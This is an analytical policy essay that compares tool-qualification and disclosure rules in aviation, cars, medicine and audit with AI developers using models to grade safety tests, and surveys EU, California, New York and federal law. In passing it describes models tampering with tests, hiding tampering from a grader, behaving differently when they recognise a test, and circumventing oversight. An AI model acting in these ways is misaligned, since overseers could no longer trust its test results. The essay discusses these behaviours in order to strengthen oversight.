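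Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Peter Wildeford's response to the Opus 4.6 declaration. Wildeford gave Anthropic credit for publishing so much detail but wrote that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight", and called for independent evaluators with real authority. Outside evaluators rarely have time to repeat every test, and a declaration can help them choose which ones to repeat. An assessor who could rerun only one of 20 tests would do well to choose one in which the model graded itself, nobody measured the grader's mistakes and several claims depend on the result. To rerun the grading, the assessor would need the stored transcripts, so the declaration should also record where the developer keeps them and who may see them.

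## Disclosure rules in aviation, cars, medicine and financial audit

Aircraft makers, carmakers, drug companies and auditors also have to decide when they can rely on a tool's work without repeating it. Their rules are in some ways a closer precedent for AI developers than open-source rules are, because a company makes the declaration and lives or large sums depend on evidence that outsiders can seldom reproduce. Unlike Spec Kit's rule, most of these rules also tie the amount of checking to what is declared, and the company that used the tool has to do most of that checking.

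### Tool qualification in aviation

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires many reviews, tests and other checks. Developers may let a tool do some of this work, but if they rely on its output without checking it, they must first show that the tool is dependable enough for the job. This is called tool qualification, and a companion standard, DO-330, sets out how to do it. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, the tool must provide at least as much confidence as the process it eliminates, reduces or automates.

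Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools for aircraft software, explains that developers must qualify an automated tool if they use it to meet a DO-178C objective and nobody verifies its output. An informational paper, *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, confirms that a tool that writes source code needs no qualification if developers verify the code independently of the tool. By that logic, developers could use an unqualified language model to write code as long as engineers then carried out every check the standard requires. By contrast, a Spec Kit contributor has to declare the model's help even after checking every line.

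When a tool needs qualification, how much it needs depends on the kind of mistake it could make and how critical the software is. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. Tool qualification levels (TQLs) run from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an error, because its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
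| Miss an error, when developers also use its result to justify dropping or reducing other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Miss an error, when they drop nothing else | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

AFuzion's *DO-330 Introduction* gives a code generator as an example of a tool that could insert an error. Such tools are treated most strictly because their errors go directly into the aircraft, whereas a faulty checking tool does harm only if it misses an existing error.

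The middle row is the most interesting one for AI developers. Suppose a model grades the transcripts of a safety test, and human testers also try to provoke the same bad behaviour. If the company treated the test as level A work, the grader would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 if the company cited its clean results as a reason to cancel the human testing. Without that testing, the company would be less likely to find the grader's mistakes, even though the grader would be no more likely to make them. The detailed declarations sketched earlier for code and safety cases have no field for the checks a company gave up because a model had done the work, and it would be worth adding one.

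An AI developer would have to set its own levels instead of adopting aviation's. AdaCore, another maker of software tools, notes that industries can use DO-330 independently of DO-178C, but each project must first establish its own criteria and levels. For AI safety evidence, the natural measure of criticality would be how much a company's decision depends on the result. A score that determines whether a model needs stronger safeguards would rank near the top.

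The qualification data go to a regulator. Under *AC 20-115C* (2013), a since-replaced advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), applicants should send specified data to the office handling their certification project. The FAA decides how closely to be involved, but applicants have to do the planned work and produce the data either way.

### Confidence levels in cars

ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, requires a company to assess how likely it is to notice a tool's mistake. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools* lists what the company must determine when planning: the tool's identity, configuration, intended use and operating environment, the highest safety level of the work, and the qualification methods.

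The company then rates the tool on two scales, which Siemens defines in its guidance for chip designers. Tool impact is TI1 if there is an argument that the tool cannot introduce an error or fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if the company has high confidence that it would prevent or detect a malfunction, TD2 if it has medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise. The two ratings together determine the tool confidence level (TCL).

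| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Validas' *What Is the Tool Confidence Level?* explains that tools at TCL2 and TCL3 need formal qualification, while tools at TCL1 do not. The name is confusing because a higher number means the company needs more evidence about the tool, not that it has more confidence in it.

The method works well on the grader from the earlier safety-case example. Staff read the 12 transcripts that model B had flagged and 300 of the other 9,988. They confirmed four cases of tampering, and the company had claimed there were fewer than 10.

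A grader that misses tampering could make a false claim look true, so its impact is TI2. Detection depends on the type of mistake. Staff read every flagged transcript and would very probably notice a false alarm, so false alarms are rated TD1. If the grader missed six cases, just enough to make the claim false, the 300 transcripts that staff read would include at least one of them only 17% of the time, so missed cases are rated TD3. Because the company has to plan for the worse kind of mistake, the grader is at TCL3.

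The company could improve detection by reading more, but it would need to read about 3,900 unflagged transcripts for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six. If staff read every unflagged transcript, the grader would save no work, so there would be no reason to qualify it. It would take less work to qualify the grader by hiding 200 transcripts with known tampering among ordinary ones and counting how many of the 200 it flags. If it flagged 160, its catch rate would be about 80%, well above the 40% that the claim requires, though real tampering may be harder to spot than planted examples.

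In the earlier declaration, the company listed this unmeasured catch rate as a "known gap" and made the claim anyway. The car industry's method would have required the company to measure the rate before relying on the grader.

The ratings are a weak point. The trade site Design & Reuse considers them likely to be subjective, and companies have a reason to choose TD1 because it avoids qualification. An AI developer might argue that a second model reviews the grader's work and would catch its mistakes, which would move the grader from TCL3 to TCL1. If both models miss the same mistakes, that rating is wrong. A developer could make the rating less subjective by allowing TD1 only when it has measured how many planted mistakes the second model catches.

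### The FDA's draft guidance on medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from the decision that the evidence will support. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers AI that produces information about the safety, effectiveness or quality of a drug. The law firm Faegre Drinker, in Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What Information to Provide* (2025), describes a seven-step process for assessing whether a model's output is credible enough for a specific "context of use":

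1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning the model's role and the other evidence that bears on the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

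Risk in the third step depends on how much influence the model has compared with other evidence and on how serious a wrong decision would be. Suppose a company uses a model to measure tumours on scans in a drug trial. If two radiologists also measure every tumour, the model has little influence. If the model's measurements alone determine whether the drug appears to work, the risk is high and the model needs much stronger evidence. A company that can't supply that evidence could have radiologists measure the tumours too.

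AI developers could apply this reasoning to their safety cases almost unchanged. For example, a model that grades one of five independent tests has less influence than one that grades the only test behind a claim. The FDA's draft is less useful for the written argument in a safety case, because it excludes AI used only for tasks such as drafting a submission, provided the use doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of the results. Spec Kit's maintainers, by contrast, want contributors to disclose even AI-written replies to reviewers.

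The draft is not binding, and the US health department's database still listed it as a draft in July 2026. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* also calls it a draft and reports a significant increase in drug applications that use AI. Companies don't automatically have to submit their assessment. IntuitionLabs, which sells software to drug companies, advises them to ask the FDA early whether, when and where to submit it.

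### What auditors must document

Financial auditors check a company's accounts and keep a file of the evidence behind their opinion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its standard *AS 1215*, in the version that takes effect on 15 December 2026, requires the file to show who performed the work, who reviewed it and when. The file must also allow an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit to understand what the team did, found and concluded.

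These requirements identify people, so they resemble the Linux kernel's sign-off more than a declaration of AI use. The experienced-outsider test would still be a good standard for safety evidence. In the harness example, a reader who saw only the final score of 15% couldn't have known that a change in how timeouts were treated had lowered it from 20%.

The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) deals with software that analyses electronic records, for example by finding every sale where the shipping date doesn't match the invoice. This software can check all of a company's transactions and flag hundreds of items, so the amendments specify what auditors should consider when they investigate those items. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

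Under another provision, auditors who use one procedure for several purposes must achieve the objective of each. AI developers could use the same rule. For example, a company might scan transcripts to find incidents it needs to fix, then cite the scan as evidence that incidents are rare. Finding some incidents is enough for the first purpose, but for the second the company must also estimate how many the scan missed.

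Auditors must also evaluate electronic information that a company received from elsewhere and passed on to them. They must understand where it came from and how the company received, maintained and processed it, and they must do some testing (PCAOB, 2025). An outside assessor who works from transcripts supplied by an AI developer has a similar problem, because the set may be incomplete even if every transcript is genuine. Anthropic, for example, discovered that its July search for incidents had missed some.

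None of this specifically requires auditors to declare AI. The PCAOB stated that its amendments don't address matters specific to artificial intelligence. According to CalCPA, an association of Californian accountants, audit firms assume that the older standards permit AI if firms validate it properly, but there is no formal safe harbour. In Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025), PCAOB board member Christina Ho called for clear principles on how firms should validate and document AI.

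The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) has been more specific. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) divides the record between the audit file and the firm's central records. For an AI tool that performs audit procedures, the file may need to contain:

- what the tool does and how it contributes to the evidence
- the version, any changes to its configuration, and the data or prompts that the team entered
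- why the team considered the tool suitable and the input data complete and accurate
- evidence that the firm had approved the tool
- how the team used the output to reach its conclusion

The firm centrally keeps the longer account of the tool's development, testing and governance. The more widely it uses a tool, the more of the record it can keep that way. Similarly, an AI developer that uses one grader in 50 tests could publish a single account of the grader's accuracy and cite it in each test's declaration.

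The FRC asks for less documentation when people check a tool's output. If an audit team uses a language model to research a company and checks all its output against the cited sources, the team may need to document less about the model. The audit file may not need to mention tools that draft working papers or answer questions about the firm's methods. The FRC worries that too much documentation would take time away from the audit.

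Its main example shows why auditors need to know more than which items a tool flagged. A team runs a tool that looks for unusual accounting entries, and the tool flags some because their values are uncommon for entries with the same description. The team finds that the flagged values are correct, which suggests that the unflagged entries may be the odd ones. It checks those too and discovers that their descriptions are wrong. The transactions are genuine, but the team finds the mistake only because it asked why the tool had flagged the others. Staff who read only the transcripts a grader has flagged, and dismiss each false alarm separately, could easily miss a pattern like this.

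### The four-point comparison

| Rule | Who receives the declaration | What triggers it | What has to follow | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spec Kit | Maintainers and anyone who reads the pull request | Almost any AI help | Nothing specific; maintainers choose how closely to read | The rule sets no penalty |
| Aviation (DO-330) | The certification authority | Relying on a tool for a required process without verifying its output | The applicant qualifies the tool to a set level; the authority decides how much to inspect | The authority can withhold approval |
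| Cars (ISO 26262) | The company's safety staff, its customers and any outside assessor | Using a tool to develop safety-related electronics | The company rates the tool and qualifies it at TCL2 or TCL3 | Mainly lost contracts and legal liability |
| Medicine (FDA draft) | The FDA, when the company submits the assessment | Using AI output to support a decision about a drug | The company tests the model in proportion to the risk; the FDA weighs the evidence | The FDA can reject the evidence |
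| US audit (PCAOB) | The audit file, open to reviewers and inspectors | Any audit work, with or without AI | The auditor investigates what the analysis finds and records who did and reviewed the work | The regulator can fine or bar the auditor |
| UK audit (FRC) | The audit file and the firm's central records, open to inspectors | Using AI in an audit procedure | The team shows that the tool was suitable and how it used the output | The regulator can penalise breaches of the auditing standards |

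In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to the FAA or the FDA can be a crime, whether or not the statement concerns AI. The PCAOB's *All Academics Updates* reports that in March 2024 the regulator sanctioned five audit firms for violations related to audit documentation and disclosure of who had worked on audits. Inspection of AI records is less developed, and DataSnipper, which sells audit software, advises UK firms to prepare their documentation before inspections catch up.

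These rules differ from open-source disclosure mainly in what has to happen next. A Spec Kit contributor writes one sentence, and a volunteer decides whether to spend another hour on the code. In aviation and cars, the company that relies on the tool has to do the extra work before anyone accepts the result, so the evidence exists however closely the recipient reads it. The link between relying on a tool and having to do extra work is looser in medicine, where the guidance is a draft, and looser still in audit, where much depends on the auditor's professional judgement.

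Requiring the company to do the work suits AI developers better than open-source projects. An AI developer has the staff, logs and model it needs to measure the model's error rate. A newcomer who wants to fix one bug can't be expected to do that, and a project that demanded it would lose most of its contributors.

The trigger for these requirements also differs. Aviation's rules require a tool to be qualified when people rely on its output without checking it, and UK auditors can document less when they have checked a tool's output. This avoids much of the saturation problem, because even if AI assists nearly every change, far fewer changes may depend on unchecked work.

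Companies could abuse that exemption by counting a quick glance as verification. The danger is smaller in aviation, because DO-178C specifies what developers have to verify and how thoroughly. AI developers have not agreed on what it takes to verify a safety test. In the harness example, an engineer approved the change after three minutes, and a company that wanted to avoid qualification could claim that the engineer had verified it.

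An exemption can also leave gaps in the record. If a model later proves unreliable at a task, a company will want to find all the work the model did, including work that someone checked. The car industry's method handles this better, because companies identify and rate every tool they use and qualify only those that need it. AI developers could log every use of a model and reserve the expensive testing for uses where nobody verifies the output.

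### Qualifying a tool that keeps changing

Tool qualification developed around compilers, code generators and test programs. An engineer can fix the version of a compiler and normally get the same output from the same input. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, a small change in the prompt can alter its performance, and its vendor may replace it within weeks. The objection is that last month's test results may not reliably predict how the model will behave on today's work.

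Random variation is the easiest part to handle, because a company can measure an error rate even if it can't predict individual errors. A grader that catches all of 300 planted cases probably misses fewer than about 1% of similar ones, and showing a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many cases. The company would also have to repeat the test for each new build. Reusing the same cases saves work, but they may leak into the training data, which would make a good score weaker evidence.

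The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance*, published in March 2026, gives the most detailed answer. It assumes that an audit firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so approval for summarising board minutes wouldn't cover searching contracts for leases. Because firms usually can't inspect a model's training data or internal logic, testing its output may matter more than it does for other tools. Tests may cover ordinary cases, edge cases, a diverse range of other cases and the model's known weaknesses.

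Certification also doesn't have to be permanent. A firm might recertify a tool for reasons such as an update that materially changes performance, a materially different use, problems that staff observe, new rules or the passage of time. Between certifications, the firm can monitor the tool for patterns of failure. Central testing may provide less confidence if staff write their own prompts, so the FRC suggests reviewing the output more extensively in that case. When a few teams use a new tool before full certification, they often also carry out the traditional procedure in full.

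Other standard-setters seem to think the existing framework can handle new technology. The *Public Policy and Technical Alert February 2026* (2026), from the US Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), summarises roundtables held by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Participants broadly agreed that the board's quality-management standards were a strong foundation for managing the risks of new technology. This is the opinion of people who work with those standards, and it doesn't show how well the standards have worked for AI.

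The FRC's reply deals well with tools that change, but it lets firms set the hardest number, which is how many deficient outputs to tolerate. This is reasonable, because a tool that makes some mistakes may still improve an audit if it finds problems that people would have missed. But an AI developer that sets its own pass mark, tests its own model and wants to release it has more freedom than an aircraft maker, whose qualification level is set by a published table.

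In its guidance, the FRC is also fairly optimistic about using models to check models. It accepts that even the same model can meaningfully review its earlier output if the firm prompts it with different priorities, though a new prompt may leave the model's blind spots in place. The FRC sees further benefit in using different models.

Unlike a compiler, some models can also recognise a qualification test. A model used as a grader might be more careful with an obvious set of test transcripts than with the next 10,000 ordinary ones. Planting cases with known answers in its normal work reduces this risk, provided they look real.

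An AI developer has an advantage over an audit firm that rents its model from a vendor, because it can freeze the build that grades its tests and keep using it for years. But the models under test keep improving. A frozen grader that caught 80% of one model's tampering might catch far less of a more capable successor's, because the successor could hide it better. The developer should therefore treat each new model as a materially different use and requalify the grader on examples of tampering as subtle as the new model could produce.

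## The law and the reputational cost of disclosure for AI developers

An aviation authority can withhold approval from an aircraft if its maker relied on an unqualified tool. The laws covering AI developers are newer and mostly deal with whether a company assesses its models and publishes the results. The reports that California and New York require don't have to state whether people or AI produced an assessment. The EU comes somewhat closer to requiring such a statement. Most declarations of AI involvement are therefore voluntary, and companies have commercial reasons to make some and avoid others.

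### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk. These companies can sign a code of practice to show how they meet those duties. The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) notes that following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act.

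Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must adopt a risk framework that describes how they allocate responsibility for assessing and reducing risk. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that they must also send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office before placing a model on the market. Measure 7.1 of the code requires the report to describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate models. A company that used a model to grade that model's own safety test would apparently have to report it.

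This is the closest the code comes to a declaration of AI involvement, but it is organised by model rather than by evidence. If model A graded model B's test, that use belongs in the report on model A, and someone reading only the report on model B could miss it. A developer might also be able to comply with a general sentence about using the model for evaluations.

According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, the code requires companies to have independent external evaluators test their models, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the company can't find a qualified evaluator.

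California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

*California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In AGORA's copy of the law, such a company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion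 in damage.

SB 53's clause about evaluators closely resembles Spec Kit's requirement to state the extent of AI help, but it distinguishes evaluators by whom they work for, not by whether they are human. A company could have its own model write, run and grade every test, report that no outsiders took part, and comply. If an outside evaluator used the same model to grade the transcripts, the company would report that work as third-party involvement. Legislators could add "and AI models" to the clause, but most companies could then truthfully answer "extensively", and readers would learn very little from that.

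SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of internal use, normally every three months. A company that lets a model repair its own tests should consider that use, but it doesn't have to list the tests.

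SB 53 makes it slightly safer for a developer to say nothing about AI involvement than to declare it in detail. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company could break this rule by writing that staff had read every transcript when a model had read most of them. It would run much less risk by not mentioning who had read them. The law also penalises large developers that don't follow their own frameworks, so one that promises in its framework to declare AI involvement takes on a liability that companies without such a promise avoid.

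New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes New York's and California's transparency reports as identical, so New York's will have the same gap as California's.

Legislators in both states considered requiring audits. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that neither final law requires audits. A company must report how far outsiders were involved, but it can therefore report that none were.

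### The exemption for reviewed text

Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. The duty doesn't apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

A system card drafted by a model would probably come under this duty, since it informs the public about the risks of a widely used product. But the exemption would nearly always apply, because staff normally review system cards and the company takes editorial responsibility for them. The article doesn't specify how closely the reviewer has to read. The company can hold editorial responsibility itself, so no individual has to put their name to the text.

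The exemption makes sense for a newspaper, whose readers mainly want to know that someone has checked the article and will correct mistakes. The Linux kernel's developers made a similar choice when they agreed to drop the AI trailer and kept the human sign-off. The exemption works less well for safety evidence, because an editor can compare a report's wording with its data but can't tell from either how many cases of tampering a grader missed.

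Article 50(4) also covers only the text. If a model grades 10,000 transcripts and an employee writes up the result, the published text needs no label, even though the evidence came from AI.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

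The bills differ in who does the checking. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. It relies on independent verification organisations. The revised FRONTIER Act also relies on them, and it sets no binding federal safety standards.

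In their comparison of the proposals, Hashim and colleagues mention no requirement to disclose AI's role in producing safety evidence. The comparison is short, so it may have left out such a requirement. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act could also add one, since they were still seeking comments when they announced their outline in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

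The SAFE AI Act could also lead to declarations indirectly. It would allow CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, to require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". CAISI could hardly enforce this without records of which work people did and which work models did. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Rule on who produces or checks an assessment | Duty to declare AI's part |
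|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Applies to companies that sign it | Independent external evaluators, with exemptions | Partial: companies report how they use a model to evaluate models |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4) | Enacted | None | Only for published text, with an exemption for reviewed text |
| SB 53 | In force | Companies report the extent of third-party involvement | None |
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | None in its transparency reports |
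| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | None that Hashim and colleagues mention |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | Independent verification organisations | None that Hashim and colleagues mention |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification organisations | None that Hashim and colleagues mention |

Frontier developers may hire external safety auditors before any of these bills passes. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, has given them until 31 December to do so.

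### Why companies would declare selectively

An AI developer that sells coding tools can advertise them by announcing that it uses AI to write its own code. It gains much less by announcing that a model graded its own safety test, because people who read safety evidence want to know that someone independent produced it.

Companies can also declare AI use but disclose only the flattering facts about it. A company might announce that a model read all 10,000 transcripts, far more than its staff could have read, without saying that nobody measured how many problems the model missed. The number of companies that declare AI use would therefore be a poor measure of their candour.

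There is little evidence of how much an honest declaration harms a company. The experiments on trust by Schilke and Reimann and by Long, described earlier, didn't concern safety tests. Anthropic received both praise and criticism for its declaration about Opus 4.6 and has since published more detailed ones, so the harm was evidently tolerable for at least one company.

Disclosure may do more harm to the reputation of a company known for its caution. In October 2026, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill made the company's safety-first pitch "ring hollow". This was one journalist's view of a leaked lobbying document, not of a declaration. Still, critics can use a company's documents to attack its reputation, and a rival that had never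 emphasised safety would have less to lose from the same admission.

AI developers face different incentives from open-source contributors. Only a few companies lead the field, so readers can remember each one's record, whereas an unknown contributor can disappear after one pull request. A company also has much more at stake, since it may be risking a product launch rather than a single merge.

An open-source contributor discloses AI assistance mainly to a maintainer who wants to review the code, but a company's declaration also reaches investors, competitors and people who may sue it. If the declaration included the sentence "nobody has measured how often the grader misses tampering", a competitor's sales staff could quote it, and a claimant could use it to argue that the company knew its evidence was weak. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models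 take against third parties, which would make such a sentence even more useful in court. A cautious lawyer might advise the company to omit the sentence, or not to investigate the grader's error rate at all.

A maintainer who distrusts a declaration can also refuse the work. SB 53 gives no official that power over a model. Customers can buy from another developer, but few will read a system card closely enough to find a reason to. The MONITOR Act would give a regulator a power similar to a maintainer's, and Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Under the Act, an incomplete declaration could delay a release, but so could an honest one that revealed weak evidence.

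### Would silence give a company away?

Companies might eventually disclose everything even if no law required it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers who can prove their claims may end up disclosing even bad news: buyers who know that a seller could have disclosed something treat silence as a bad sign.

Suppose four AI developers have safety evidence that readers would score at 90, 70, 30 and 20 out of 100 if they knew exactly how it was produced. If no developer discloses this, readers give each one the average, 52.5. The first two gain by disclosing. Readers then know that the two silent developers average 25, so the third discloses as well, and readers can infer that the fourth's score is 20.

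Now suppose that declaring loses any company 15 points through hostile headlines and legal risk. The first two still declare and end up with 75 and 55. The third would get 15 points by declaring and 25 by staying silent, so it stays silent, as does the fourth. Readers therefore learn most about AI involvement at the two companies with the best evidence.

The process also fails if companies can lie without being caught, or if readers don't realise there was anything to declare. Few people outside the field would notice that a system card didn't name its graders. A useful remedy has to make omissions visible, reduce the penalty for honesty or make lies easier to catch.

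### A common form

If every company filled in the same fields, readers would notice a blank one. A company that admitted using a model as a grader would also stand out less, because its competitors would have to answer the same question. SB 53 offers little help because, as another California Assembly committee analysis notes, it "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The EU code's separate transparency chapter already has a standard form for documenting models, so a form is at least feasible.

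A fixed form can go out of date quickly, because models may soon do jobs that one written in 2026 doesn't list. Companies may also interpret the same field differently, as open-source projects do with "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated". A regulator could keep the form short and revise it every year. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to review some of the law's definitions annually.

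### Confidential filing and trade secrets

A company might be more candid if competitors and journalists couldn't read its declaration. SB 53 already has a suitable channel. Large developers file their summaries of internal-use assessments confidentially. Only officials with a specific need to know may see them, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law. That exemption may not stop someone suing the company from seeking the company's own copy.

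Fewer people can find mistakes in a confidential filing than in a published one. Mowshowitz and Wildeford could criticise Anthropic's evidence only because Anthropic had published it. A confidential filing is also useless if the office that receives it has nobody qualified to read it or no power to act on it.

Some of the material needs protection. Test questions about biological weapons could help an attacker, and detailed prompts may reveal valuable methods. But a competitor can copy almost nothing from knowing that model B graded its own transcripts and that staff read 312 of the 10,000. Companies could publish facts like these and file the prompts and transcripts confidentially.

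SB 53 lets a company redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. This rule is sensible because a regulator could later check whether an embarrassing fact redacted as a trade secret really was one.

### Protection for honest declarations

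The US aviation regulator, the FAA, offers leniency to people who report their own safety violations. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report unsafe events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. If someone reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, though it may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. People may be more willing to report to NASA because it has no power over their licences.

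This protects individuals who made a mistake. An AI developer usually decides in advance to let a model grade a test, often to save time, so it can't easily call the choice inadvertent. The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is a closer parallel because it covers airlines and other regulated companies. These companies can avoid a civil penalty for an inadvertent violation if they report it promptly, before the FAA discovers it, and correct the cause.

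For AI developers, the protection should cover the declaration and not the conduct it describes. A regulator could promise not to penalise a company for writing "error rate not measured", but still act if the company relied on that test to release a dangerous model. The EU code follows a similar principle for serious incidents. Samwald and colleagues wrote that reporting one is "not an admission of wrongdoing".

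The main objection is that companies could abuse the protection by listing every weakness in a long appendix and then claiming immunity. Keeping the underlying conduct punishable would prevent the worst abuse. The objection that no regulator can protect a company from bad publicity is harder to answer. In the example with four companies, the third company would be sure to gain from declaring only if legal protection reduced the points lost by doing so from 15 to less than 5.

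### Penalties for false declarations

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by the law's main duties.

Suppose an honest declaration would delay a launch and cost a company $20 million, and investigators would catch a false one 10% of the time. Under the earlier model of a contributor's choice, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million to make honesty cheaper. A $1 million penalty wouldn't be enough even if detection were certain. If caught, the company might also lose customers' trust, which could well cost more than the fine.

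Very large penalties could also punish honest mistakes, since staff may misremember who wrote a test. A company afraid of ruinous fines would have its lawyers replace clear statements with vague ones. Legislators could reserve the highest penalties for statements the company knew were false, but they would also have to penalise deliberate omissions, because otherwise companies would still be safest saying nothing.

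### Inspecting the logs

Penalties deter few companies if nobody can tell whether a declaration is true. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) describes how governments responded to dangerous twentieth-century technologies with inspections, verification protocols and institutional monitoring. An inspector could compare an AI developer's declaration with its session logs.

Random sampling, suggested earlier for engineers' own entries, would also work here. But checking the entries that the most important claims depend on would be more effective, since the company has little reason to lie about the rest.

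Government evaluators working inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could inspect its logs with little notice. Independent verification organisations would need a legal right to see them. In either case, the logs may contain confidential data about customers, staff or security, and a leak from an organisation that inspects several companies could harm all of them. Because the company runs the logging system, inspectors would also have to test whether the system records everything.

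Employees can reveal what the logs don't record. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents from retaliation for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees are likely to know whether a person or a model graded a test. But the Act doesn't require developers to declare AI involvement, so an employee who reported only that the company had omitted it might not be protected. If the Act required that declaration, the omission would be a violation, and employees who reported it would be protected.

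### Small companies

A system of logs and declarations costs a small company not much less than a large one. If it cost $1 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue and 20% for one with $5 million.

SB 53 avoids this problem by limiting its main duties to large developers. The original FRONTIER Act also set different requirements for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In the EU code, Samwald and colleagues allow smaller companies simpler ways to comply and possible exemptions from some reporting.

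But revenue is an imperfect guide to danger. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. A small developer may also rely more on AI to produce its evidence because it has fewer staff. The model it uses may belong to another company, which would then hold the most detailed logs. One compromise would let small developers write a one-page declaration by hand and require logs only for models above a certain capability level.

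### When a declaration replaces a check

A regulator that receives a detailed declaration may feel that it has dealt with the risk. The company may feel the same, especially if it can tick a box for "error rate not measured" without consequences.

The tobacco industry is an extreme example of why disclosure isn't enough. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes a warning from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. The California report therefore recommended independent verification of AI companies' claims. ARI argues that without a strong verification requirement, California might enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. Stanford Law School's *Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that SB 53 aligns only partially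 or vaguely with ten principles for governing AI.

In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for mandatory, independent audits and safety standards set by the government. They welcomed the companies' voluntary transparency but wrote that it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". This is a good argument for audits, but it is a weak argument against declarations, because without them an auditor has to spend time finding out which model graded which test.

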